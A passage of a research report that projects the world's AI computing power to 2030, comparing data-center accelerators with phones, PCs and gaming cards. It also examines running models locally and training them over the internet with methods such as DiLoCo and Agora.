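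Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports an International Energy Agency forecast that the extra demand will equal Great Britain's consumption. The article describes power grids as a tighter limit than chips and counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. The property company JLL expects the capacity of all data centers, including those that do no AI work, to grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030 (EconoTimes, *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*, 2026).

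Both forecasts are hard to reconcile with growth of 2.5 times a year. If the electric power for AI doubles by 2030 and computing power per watt triples, total computing power would grow about sixfold, from 50 million to 300 million H100e. Reaching that total would require annual additions to rise by only about a third each year.

JLL's figures give a similar result. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center, holds 1.5 million H100e and draws about a gigawatt. If AI used all 97 gigawatts of new capacity, with twice as much compute per gigawatt as Colossus 2, the additions would total about 290 million H100e.

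Companies can get around grid limits by installing their own gas turbines or buying power from a plant next door, and forecasters may be underestimating how much they will pay to do so. But the gap is very large. If annual additions kept growing 2.5 times a year, the total would reach about 1.9 billion H100e at the end of 2030. Even at five times the compute per gigawatt of Colossus 2, that would take about 250 gigawatts, more than JLL expects for all the world's data centers combined.

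### Money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. That amount was barely higher in mid-2024 than in early 2023, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Growth in compute of 2.5 times a year is therefore the product of a factor of about 1.5 from more compute per dollar and about 1.7 from higher spending.

If spending stopped growing, annual additions of computing power would still grow by about half each year. They would level off only if spending fell by about a third every year, or if spending stayed flat and computing power stopped getting cheaper.

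Rising spending has become harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Chip shares then lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money and give shareholders a reason to ask for restraint, though they do not cancel any orders. Because five companies own most of the accelerators, a decision by two or three of them to buy fewer would show up in the world total.

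The main counterargument is demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for inference grows roughly tenfold each year, faster than supply, and predicts that prices for the best models will rise. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If customers keep paying, the cloud companies can probably find lenders.

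TrendForce forecasts that the largest cloud companies will raise capital spending by 50 percent in 2027. If compute per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, that spending would be enough to add about 2.2 times as much compute as in 2026. But TrendForce also expects higher memory prices to absorb more than the entire increase in spending, so a dollar may buy less additional compute than it did in recent years.

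### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The near term is easier to forecast because a data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, and most sites that will open by 2028 are already under construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100e in December 2027. It started from 10 million in March 2025 and assumed growth of 2.25 times a year. This report estimates 50 million for the end of 2026, so reaching 100 million a year later would take sales of about 50 million in 2027, or 1.7 times those of 2026. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, they would be about 73 million in 2027, and the total would reach roughly 120 million.

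At Colossus 2's compute per gigawatt, adding 73 million H100e in one year would take almost 50 gigawatts, half of what JLL expects the whole industry to add by 2030. Rubin chips will need less power for the same work, so the trend could continue in 2027, but Dean's slower path looks more likely.

For 2028 to 2030, the electricity forecasts suggest that annual additions will grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year. If spending stays flat and computing power per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate, the factor would be about 1.5. Both are far below the recent 2.5. A sensible range is 1.3 to 2, though the upper end would require power companies to build much faster than the IEA and JLL expect. Nvidia's first few quarters of Rubin revenue will provide an early test. If quarterly additions do not speed up once those chips ship in volume, the slowdown that Epoch AI could not confirm in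 2026 was probably real.

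## Projecting both pools to 2030 and comparing them

At the end of 2026, phones, PCs and gaming cards together hold about 42 million H100e, measured by operations, and data-center operators have bought about 50 million. Data centers took the lead only during 2026. At the end of 2025, the devices held about 29 million and data-center operators had bought about 20 million.

### The two pools at the end of 2026

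The table adds up the earlier counts. All figures are in millions of H100e, with ranges in brackets.

| | By operations | By bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI phones | 24 (20–43) | 21 (17–33) |
| PCs with an NPU | 3.8 (2.6–6.1) | 7.0 (4.8–10.9) |
| Gaming graphics cards | 14 (7–20) | 21 (10–30) |
| Machines with large unified memory | no figure | 0.3 (0.1–0.9) |
| **Dispersed pool** | **42 (30–69)** | **49 (32–75)** |
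| Data-center accelerators sold | 50 (42–57) | about 52 |
| Data-center accelerators running | 31–39 | 32–41 |

The low end of each range for the dispersed pool is the sum of all the low estimates, and the high end is the sum of all the high ones, so the true total probably lies well inside the range. The bandwidth figure for data centers is Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, about 21 million H100e, scaled up on the assumption that bandwidth grew in 2026 as fast as operations did. The projection leaves out machines with large unified memory because they add less than 1 percent by bandwidth.

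Epoch AI's accelerator count excludes Nvidia's gaming cards, so adding the two pools counts no card twice. It also excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars, which appear in neither pool. This omission is small for now, since the consulting firm Deloitte put 2026 sales of AI chips for cars, robots and drones at under $5 billion.

Data centers overtook consumer devices in annual additions of computing power before they overtook them in total. In 2025, device owners and data-center operators each added about 13 million H100e. In 2026, data centers added about 30 million and device owners about 15 million. Both device figures include roughly 3 million a year for gaming cards.

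### How the projection works

Next year's stock is this year's stock, minus what owners retire, plus what they buy. For devices,

*D*(*t*) = *D*(*t* − 1) − *R*(*t*) + *a*(*t*),

where *R*(*t*) is the compute that owners retire in year *t* and *a*(*t*) is the compute they add. The same equation gives the data-center stock, *A*(*t*).

Retirements follow the survival curves used for the device counts. The projection applies the six-year curve to phones and PCs from 2027, because the memory shortage makes people keep them longer. It applies the five-year curve to accelerators, which Epoch AI thinks last three to six years.

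Additions of phones and PCs are again *S* × *h* × *c* (shipments, AI-capable share and compute per device), so their growth is the product of three factors:

*a*(*t*) / *a*(*t* − 1) = [*S*(*t*) / *S*(*t* − 1)] × [*h*(*t*) / *h*(*t* − 1)] × [*c*(*t*) / *c*(*t* − 1)].

For phones in 2027, the factors are 0.87 for shipments, 1.16 for the GenAI share and 1.10 for speed, which multiply to 1.11. For accelerators, growth in additions equals growth in spending times growth in compute per dollar.

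The total stock of computing power and the amount added each year grow at different rates, so comparing one pool's growth in stock with the other's growth in additions is misleading. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while new compute rose 2.7-fold. The gap is much wider for phones and PCs, whose additions should rise about 11 percent in 2027 while their stock rises by more than 40 percent, because nearly all the AI-capable ones are under three years old and owners are retiring few of them. Comparing the 11 percent with the tripling would make data centers look far more dominant than they are.

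Differences in annual growth compound quickly. If computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year in data centers and 1.3 a year in devices, it would multiply by 15.6 and 2.2 respectively over three years. The ratio of data-center to device computing power would rise about sevenfold, from 1.2 at the end of 2026 to 8.5 at the end of 2029. The scenarios show that 1.3 is realistic for devices. Data centers have recently grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, but electricity forecasts make it hard to believe that they will keep doing so through 2029.

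### Three scenarios

In the central scenario, the memory shortage ends in 2028. Data centers add 51 million H100e in 2027, as in Dean's slower path. Their additions then grow 1.4-fold a year, the top of the range that the electricity forecasts suggest. Phone and PC shipments follow IDC's forecast through 2027 and then grow 3 percent a year.

In the second scenario, the shortage persists through 2030 because AI companies keep outbidding everyone else for memory. Data centers grow faster, and phone and PC shipments never recover from their 2027 level.

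In the third scenario, data-center spending stays level in 2027, while companies finish the sites they have started, then falls by two-thirds in 2028 and stays there. Compute per dollar keeps rising by 50% a year, so the compute added each year halves in 2028 and then starts growing again.

| Assumption | Shortage persists | Shortage ends in 2028 | Spending collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center additions in 2027, millions of H100e | 60 | 51 | 45 |
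| Yearly factor for those additions, 2028–2030 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5, then 1.5 |
| Phone and PC shipments, yearly, 2028–2030 | flat | +3% | +9% |
| AI-capable share, yearly factor, 2028–2030 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Speed of the average new device, yearly, 2028–2030 | +10% | +15% | +20% |
| Total compute in gaming cards, yearly, from 2027 | +5% | +10% | +15% |

Phones and PCs add 13.1 million H100e in 2027 in all three scenarios, because that year's memory contracts are largely settled. From 2028, their annual additions grow 20% a year if the memory shortage persists, 29% if it ends and 43% if data-center spending collapses. The AI-capable share rises equally fast in all three scenarios. A long shortage raises it by removing cheap phones from the market, while cheap memory raises it by letting more of those phones qualify, and the two effects are about the same size.

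The growth rates for gaming cards are judgments that assume a level number of cards in use.

| End of year | Shortage persists: devices / data centers (ratio) | Shortage ends in 2028 | Spending collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 42 / 50 (1.2) | 42 / 50 (1.2) | 42 / 50 (1.2) |
| 2027 | 55 / 107 (1.9) | 56 / 98 (1.8) | 57 / 92 (1.6) |
| 2028 | 70 / 193 (2.7) | 73 / 165 (2.3) | 76 / 111 (1.5) |
| 2029 | 87 / 318 (3.6) | 94 / 256 (2.7) | 103 / 136 (1.3) |
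| 2030 | 106 / 501 (4.7) | 119 / 378 (3.2) | 140 / 173 (1.2) |

The figures are in millions of H100e, measured by operations, and the ratio is data-center compute divided by device compute. The digits let readers repeat the arithmetic, but the estimates are much less precise than they look.

In the central scenario, the dispersed pool nearly triples, growing about 1.3-fold a year, while its share of all AI compute falls from 46 percent to 24 percent. The pool would include about 3.2 billion GenAI phones, roughly half of all phones in use.

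The persistent shortage scenario has the widest gap and needs the most electricity. Data centers would add 488 million H100e in four years. Even at three times the compute per gigawatt of Colossus 2, that would take about 108 gigawatts, more than the 97 that JLL expects all the world's data centers to add. A long shortage could also limit accelerator production, since accelerators need HBM. If data centers grew only as fast as in the central scenario while device sales stayed depressed, the ratio of data center to device compute in 2030 would be 3.6 instead of 4.7.

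A collapse would directly help devices by freeing up memory production. According to Epoch AI, AI chips consumed more than 90 percent of all HBM in 2025. If orders fell, memory makers would have few other customers for HBM and could turn the production lines back to ordinary DRAM. If phone shipments grew 9 percent a year, they would return to about 1.23 billion in 2030, close to their 2025 level.

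Falling demand might also make accelerators cheaper. Epoch AI notes that most AI hardware spending goes to Nvidia, whose GPUs deliver less compute per dollar than some custom chips because of their relatively high margins. Nvidia could cut prices substantially to keep its customers, and each dollar of a smaller budget would then buy more compute than the scenario assumes.

### When data centers overtake

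The year depends on the measure and on whether a chip counts when a company buys it or when it starts running.

| Measure | Chips sold | Chips running |
|---|---|---|
| Annual additions, operations | level in 2025, ahead in 2026 | 2026 |
| Total operations | second half of 2026 | 2027 |
| Total memory bandwidth | around the end of 2026 | 2027 |
| Total memory capacity | after 2030 in the central scenario | after 2030 |

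If the device pool is at the top of its range, 69 million H100e, and grows as fast as in the central scenario, it will reach about 92 million by the end of 2027. Data centers would then overtake it late that year, at 98 million, if all chips sold are counted, but not until 2028 if only running chips are counted.

The central scenario assumes that the bandwidth of the average new phone or PC grows 5 percent a year and that the total bandwidth of gaming cards grows 7 percent a year. Both rates are lower than those for operations, in line with the record of mid-range gaming cards. Devices then reach about 110 million H100e by bandwidth in 2030. Data centers reach about 390 million if their bandwidth keeps pace with their operations. That is about 3.5 times the device total, close to the ratio for operations.

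Memory capacity is the exception. At 8 GB per phone and 16 GB per PC, the devices in use at the end of 2026 already hold as much memory as almost 190 million H100s, more than three times as much as the accelerators do. Their lead lasts through 2030 in the central scenario. But this memory is split across billions of separate machines, so the lead is a poor guide to which models the pool could run.

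Data centers also stay narrowly ahead through 2030 in the collapse scenario. Devices would regain the lead in 2030 if data centers added fewer than about 25 million H100e a year from 2028. That is less than they added in 2026, and because compute per dollar keeps improving, additions would fall that low only if spending were cut more deeply and for longer than the scenario assumes.

### Which assumptions matter most

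The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central scenario, where data centers hold 3.2 times as much compute as devices in 2030.

| Assumption | Central value | Alternatives | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly factor for data-center additions, 2028–2030 | 1.4 | 1.3; 2.0 | 2.8; 6.5 |
| Data-center additions in 2027, millions of H100e | 51 | 73 | 4.4 |
| Average speed of GenAI phones sold through 2026, with later models scaled to match | 40 TOPS | 35; 60 | 3.5; 2.4 |
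| Yearly gain in speed of new devices, 2028–2030 | 15% | 0%; 30% | 3.7; 2.7 |
| Yearly growth in phone and PC shipments, 2028–2030 | 3% | −5%; +8% | 3.5; 3.0 |
| Gaming-card total in 2026, millions of H100e | 14 | 7; 20 | 3.5; 3.0 |
| Average life of phones and PCs | six years | five | 3.4 |
| Average life of accelerators | five years | four; six | 3.0; 3.3 |
| Delay before accelerators start running | none | two quarters | 2.5 |

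The ratio of data-center to consumer computing power depends far more on how fast data-center additions grow than on anything else. Across the plausible range of growth rates, the ratio runs from 2.8 to 6.5. If additions somehow kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030, as they have recently, it would reach 16.

The speed of the average phone is the most important input on the device side, because phones supply more than half of the pool. It is also the least certain, because nobody publishes an average. The average phone sold is unlikely to match the 30 percent yearly gain in the table, which is Futuresource Consulting's estimate for phone NPUs.

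The ratio between the two pools depends little on when the memory shortage ends. A difference of 13 percentage points in annual shipment growth changes it from 3.5 to 3.0, because most of the swings in shipments come from cheap phones, which hold little AI compute.

Hardware lifetimes matter little as long as sales grow fast. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of the company's cumulative compute about four years after their launch.

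Forecasts of AI chip shipments offer a rough check on the device numbers, though they vary widely. ABI Research's *AI Chipset Shipments Reach 1.3 Billion in 2030* covers phones, PCs, tablets and game consoles, while its *On-Device Generative AI Expected to Drive Heterogenous AI Chipset Shipments* puts the figure at more than 1.8 billion. The central scenario has about 830 million AI-capable phones and PCs sold in 2030, out of about 1.27 billion phones and PCs in total. To reach ABI's lower figure, almost every phone and PC sold would have to be AI-capable, and the higher figure exceeds total phone and PC sales. Tablets and consoles may explain some of the difference, as may a forecast made before the shortage. Even if sales of AI-capable devices rose steadily to 1.8 billion, data centers would hold about 2.2 times as much compute as devices in 2030.

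### Earlier estimates of the world total

The best-known earlier estimate is *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts. It put the total at 3.98 × 10²¹ floating-point operations a second, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10²¹.

AI Impacts started from consulting firms' estimates of yearly world spending on GPUs instead of from device counts. It multiplied each year's spending by the operations a dollar bought, then subtracted the GPUs that had probably failed. Its best guess assumes that GPUs last six years on average. The low estimate assumes three years, which a study of the Titan supercomputer found typical in data centers, and the high estimate assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. Google's TPUs added less than 1 percent to the total.

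The figure is for 32-bit numbers. The fairest way to convert it to H100e is to multiply it by eight and divide by the H100's 8-bit rate, which gives about 16 million H100e, with a range of 6 to 31 million. The 8-bit rate is eight times the 32-bit rate on Nvidia's gaming cards since 2020, and most GPUs in early 2023 were in PCs. Dividing the original figure by the H100's 32-bit rate of 67 trillion operations a second would give 59 million H100e, which is too high because the H100's 8-bit rate is about 30 times its 32-bit rate, compared with eight times for the gaming cards. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit rate would give 2 million, which is too low because it ignores the gaming cards' own speedup at 8-bit.

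In this projection, gaming cards total 14 million H100e at the end of 2026. If that total grew about 10 percent a year, it was near 10 million in early 2023, when data centers held well under half a million. AI Impacts' best guess is about 1.6 times the 10 million estimate, which is still within its range.

Several choices push the AI Impacts estimate up. It sets no minimum memory or age, so it includes cards too old or too small to run a useful model. AI Impacts also suspected that the spending estimates included graphics units inside other chips, such as Apple's, which it priced as separate cards. But it left out the NPUs in phones, which were slow then and now hold more compute than the gaming cards. Like the current totals, its figures probably reflect maximum speeds, a weakness AI Impacts acknowledged in a December 2024 note.

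The AI Impacts page *Global computing capacity* estimated that the world's computers could together perform 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2015. AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date and possibly wrong even for 2015, but its argument against a higher estimate is still useful. Vipul Naik had estimated 10²² to 10²⁴ for 2014, which AI Impacts rejected because maintaining that much hardware would cost at least 13 percent of the world's annual economic output, even at the lowest prices it knew of.

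The same test applies to accelerator forecasts. A B200 now costs $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. If compute per dollar improves by 50 percent a year, the 203 million H100e that data centers add in 2030 under a persistent shortage would cost about $500 billion to $700 billion. If growth instead continues at 2.5-fold a year, data centers would add almost 1.2 billion H100e in 2030. The chips alone would cost $3 trillion to $4 trillion, or around 3 percent of the world's current output. That is possible, but few buyers could pay it.

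### Will devices take over the work?

A pool with 46 percent of the compute won't necessarily do 46 percent of the computing. Two consulting firms have argued opposite positions on where people will run AI models, and they disagree mainly about how the compute will be used.

Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025) argues that data centers alone cannot meet demand. The firm, which advises companies and governments on technology policy, expects compute demand for generative AI to grow 125-fold between 2024 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. It projects that inference will require 32.8 QFLOPs in 2030 and that planned data centers can supply 14.1. Closing the 18.7 QFLOP gap with more data centers would take $2.8 trillion of extra investment and 596 terawatt-hours of electricity. The firm therefore wants governments to promote a hybrid system, in which data centers train models and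 handle the hardest requests while phones, PCs, cars and other devices do much of the rest. It expects devices to do the work with up to 90 percent less power.

Access Partnership defines a QFLOP as 10³⁰ operations per second, including in its press release, *Hybrid AI Infrastructure Needed by 2030 to Meet AI Compute Demand* (2025). That cannot be right, because all the accelerators in the central scenario would together manage less than 10²⁴ operations per second in 2030. The figures make sense as yearly totals. If they are, and assuming 8-bit numbers and chips that run at full speed all year, the planned supply equals about 226 million H100e and the gap about 300 million.

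The supply figure is close to the projection. Access Partnership assumes that 40 percent of data-center work is training, so 226 million H100e for inference means about 376 million in total, compared with 378 million in the central scenario. The agreement is partly luck, since a different assumption about precision or idle time would double or halve the converted figure.

The demand figure, 32.8 QFLOPs for inference, is harder to follow because it doesn't match the assumptions in Access Partnership's appendix. There, Access Partnership says that generative AI will need 25 QFLOPs in 2030, that this will be 40 percent of all AI demand, and that training will take 10 to 25 percent of the total. Those assumptions leave 47 to 56 QFLOPs for inference.

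A larger problem is that Access Partnership treats the gap as work that devices could take over, but never estimates how much they could do. In the central scenario, the whole dispersed pool amounts to 119 million H100e in 2030. That would close about 40 percent of the gap if every phone, PC and gaming card in the world ran at full speed day and night and did no work for its owner. The usable share of the pool is far smaller.

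The report names no sponsor. Qualcomm, which sells chips for phones and laptops, later commissioned Access Partnership to prepare a study of distributed AI in South Korea. This does not show that Qualcomm paid for the 2025 report, though the report's conclusion would suit the company.

Deloitte took the opposite view in predictions published in November 2025. It expected inference to grow from a third of all AI compute in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2026, but almost all AI computing to stay in large data centers or on expensive servers that companies own. Deloitte wrote that the NPUs in phones and PCs can handle only simple requests, such as summarizing an email. The newest uses of AI depend on models that reason at length before answering, which can use more than 100 times as much compute as models that reply at once.

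Deloitte staff wrote the analysis, which lists no outside sponsor. Deloitte sells advice to the companies that build and fill data centers, so it too has an interest in the subject.

Deloitte says that demand for compute will grow four- to fivefold a year through 2030, but it cites an Epoch AI article about the electricity needed to train the largest models. Growth in the largest training runs does not measure growth in overall use of AI. Deloitte's rate is also about twice the one Access Partnership assumes.

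Deloitte's spending forecast is more useful, and it suggests that the central scenario may be too low. Deloitte expected companies to spend $250 billion to $300 billion on chips for AI data centers in 2026 and more than $400 billion in 2028. If compute per dollar improves by 50% each year, that spending would add close to 100 million H100e in 2028, compared with 71 million in the central scenario and 90 million if the shortage persists. Higher memory prices would lower that figure, and limited power supply might too.

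Deloitte seems to have been right about 2026. People have bought over a billion phones that can run generative models, but few applications make much use of that ability, and most people send their requests to a data center. The two firms disagree less about 2030. Access Partnership expects data centers to keep the training and the heaviest inference, and Deloitte concedes that computers and phones may "one day" have a much bigger role.

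How much AI work runs on consumer devices depends on whether small models improve faster than people's demands on them grow. If Osman is right that a single gaming card will soon run what now takes a 512 GB machine, more everyday work could move to home computers. But if most demand comes from agents that work for hours on long tasks, it will probably go to data centers, which have more memory and faster links.

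## How much of the pool could be put to use

The 42 million H100e in phones, PCs and gaming cards is the sum of their rated speeds. It includes closed laptops, phones in use and cards with too little memory for the job. How much of it people could use depends on the task. An owner can run one model on one machine. A group can run separate copies of a model on many machines, or connect machines over the internet to work on one model that none could handle alone.

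### One model on one device

Someone who runs a model at home needs no network or permission, so memory is the main limit. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 performed as well as the world's best models had 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, an Alibaba model with about 30 billion weights released that July, scored 53 on an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, scored 52. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 75 percent.

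Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Only about a million gaming cards have the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory. But the models in the comparison have at most 33 billion weights, so 4-bit versions would fit on any of the 4.7 million cards with 24 GB or more.

The lag is probably no longer that short. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months for October 2025, and six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. Meanwhile, the leading open models have become too large for home machines. GLM 5.2 needs 372 GB, and Osman forecast that a single RTX 5090 would not match it for about 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was four months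 behind the best closed models, a gaming card would reach that level nearly two years after they did. Even if models shrink at the faster rate Osman cites, the delay would be about 16 months.

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026). Its name indicates that it has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them per token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 17.5 GB and reads about 1.5 GB per token. An RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, could therefore hold the model and generate up to about 620 tokens a second.

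Qwen4 also runs well on cards slightly too small for it. An RTX 5080 with 4 GB of the weights left in main memory would fetch only about a third of a gigabyte per token over its slow connection to that memory, which allows about 150 tokens a second. The same card drops to about 22 tokens a second with a dense model of 30 billion weights when only 2 GB don't fit.

Compression can also make large models fit on smaller cards. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested Bonsai 2, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in which each weight takes one of only three values. Its file is 7.2 GB, and it wrote text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. That speedup is close to the ratio of the two file sizes, as expected when memory bandwidth limits speed. But on Bartlett's test of sorting requests, Bonsai 2 got 12 of 47 right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. All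 of the loss came from one field of the answer, so other tasks may not be affected.

At the other extreme, the company Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion weights, on a PC with one RTX 4090, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). Even with every weight stored in 4 bits, the model would take up 374 GB, so at least 350 GB had to be held in the computer's main memory, which requires a workstation or a server.

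| Model | Weights | Size | Machine that holds all of it | Number in use, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 2 27B | 27 billion | 7.2 GB | card with 12 GB or more | 65 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | card with 16 GB or more | 32 million |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, 4-bit | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | card with 24 GB or more | 4.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4-bit | 748 billion | 374 GB | Mac with 512 GB | about 22,000 |

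### Many separate copies

Copies of a model that work on separate tasks hardly use the network. A model writing 20 tokens a second produces around 100 bytes of text a second, and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second can carry 75,000 times as much. Thousands of machines could therefore each read a different document or check a different piece of code and send back the results.

Memory limits this use too, because the copies can't combine into a better model. A thousand phones running a model with 8 billion weights give a thousand answers of that model's quality. Picking the best answer helps when a program can check them, as with a mathematical proof, and much less when judging an answer is as hard as writing it. The copies are also slow. At 4 bits per weight, the same model could write at most 15 tokens a second on a phone that reads 60 GB of memory a second, 25 on a typical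 AI laptop, and 112 on an RTX 5060.

Some training also fits this pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which separate machines can do with a copy of the model that is a few versions old. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes (each a participant's machine or group of machines) to improve a model with 32 billion weights. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training.

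*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse on later tests than the model it started from, though nobody knows whether the decentralized method caused this. The nodes also have to download the weights again whenever the model changes. At one byte per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes about 21 minutes to download over a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

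### The network limit on joint work

Kryś and colleagues distinguish *distributed* training, in which one company coordinates several of its own sites, from *decentralized* training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. Consumer devices can take part only in decentralized training, and must do so over home internet connections.

The simplest way to share training is *data parallelism*. Every node holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After each batch, the nodes exchange and average their proposed changes to the weights, so each node sends and receives one 32-bit number per weight. In ten minutes, a connection of 60 megabits a second carries 36 billion bits. At 64 bits per weight, 32 in each direction, that is enough for about 560 million weights, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. A model of that size would be about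 a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch AI also calculated how long DeepSeek-V3 itself would take to train. Each exchange of its 671 billion weights would take about eight days, and its training took about 235,000 exchanges, so the nodes would spend 5,000 years sending data. Adding machines would not shorten this, because each one has to send and receive the full set of changes.

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that makes the exchanges much rarer:

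1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each node trains alone on its own text for a number of steps, up to several hundred.
3. Each node works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round and sends that difference.
4. The nodes average the differences, apply the result to the shared copy and begin again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic falls 500-fold and the finished model is only slightly worse. Sending the differences as 4-bit numbers reduces the traffic by another factor of eight. Together, these two changes would cut the 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3 to about 15 months.

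But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model learns less from the same computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a data center to train an equally good model. That is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model this way with anything like 10,000 nodes.

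DiLoCo also requires each node to hold the whole model in memory, and a common training method stores two more numbers for every weight. At four bytes per number, that comes to 12 bytes per weight, so a 24 GB card could train a model of at most 2 billion weights.

Consumer cards can handle larger models if each holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next machine. The machines must then exchange data for every batch, so network traffic becomes the problem again. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research dealt with this for a model of 8.6 billion weights, which it split into seven stages. Passing the results for 4,096 tokens from one stage to the next would normally mean sending 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second line. Pluralis designed the layers so that a hundredth as many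 numbers could describe their output exactly. Several machines held copies of each stage and kept them in agreement by averaging a random 5 percent of the weights every 20 steps, without pausing training.

Running a trained model across several homes is possible too, but delay matters more than bandwidth. GLM 5.2 at 4 bits would fill at least sixteen 24 GB cards, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. The median network delay among Agora's contributors was 28 milliseconds. Sixteen of these delays add up to 0.45 seconds, which limits each conversation to about two tokens a second. The chain could work on many conversations at once, but one agent with a long task would move very slowly. The Metaculus median for human-level AI would require roughly a thousand PCs, and a model spread over that many in a single chain would need 28 seconds per token.

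### What internet training runs have achieved

Epoch AI's December 2025 review found that the largest active decentralized network, Covenant AI's Templar, reached an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A frontier data center such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could reach about 3 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times as much, assuming it trains at 30 percent of its rated speed. The largest completed decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models.

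The computation used in decentralized training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continue, decentralized runs will catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks the growth might last three to six years, because the sizes of the Bitcoin network and Folding@home, a volunteer science project that peaked in 2020, suggest that decentralized training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large. It concludes that decentralized developers are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

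In its review, Epoch AI says it believes the main obstacle is recruiting enough hardware, and that developers could train at frontier scale by combining known ways of saving bandwidth. One of its own researchers, Ege Erdil, had been less optimistic. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he called training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. The review relies on methods that developers had mostly tested one at a time on much smaller models. Erdil's view seems the better guide to what home computers could do, and the review's to what small data centers could do.

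Training runs in 2026 support that reading. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet links, with open participation. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, compressed their changes to the weights more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size.

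But nobody could have joined the run with a gaming PC, because every participant needed at least eight B200s, which cost about $260,000 to $340,000 at Epoch AI's prices. With an average of 17 participants at a time, the run used around 135 data-center chips, or 340 H100e.

Agora came much closer to using the dispersed pool. Its public run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026, with 330 contributor nodes in all and about 60 at a time. The run held a steady pace of about 170,000 tokens a second even though contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of rated speed, it processed 63 percent as many tokens as a comparable run on H100s in one place. It performed 3.08 × 10²² operations in total, a hundredth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. Agora would have needed almost 11 years to match DeepSeek-V3's total.

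Avraham and colleagues describe the nodes as predominantly consumer GPUs, and 55 percent were RTX 4090s or 5090s. But the median node had 504 GB of main memory, which suggests that many were professional or rented servers with gaming cards. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages, which had 30 percent of the pooled speed, entirely on its own machines. It supplied about a quarter of the nodes in the stages between them.

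The pooled speed was about 40 H100e on 16-bit numbers, which is over the 16 H100e that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

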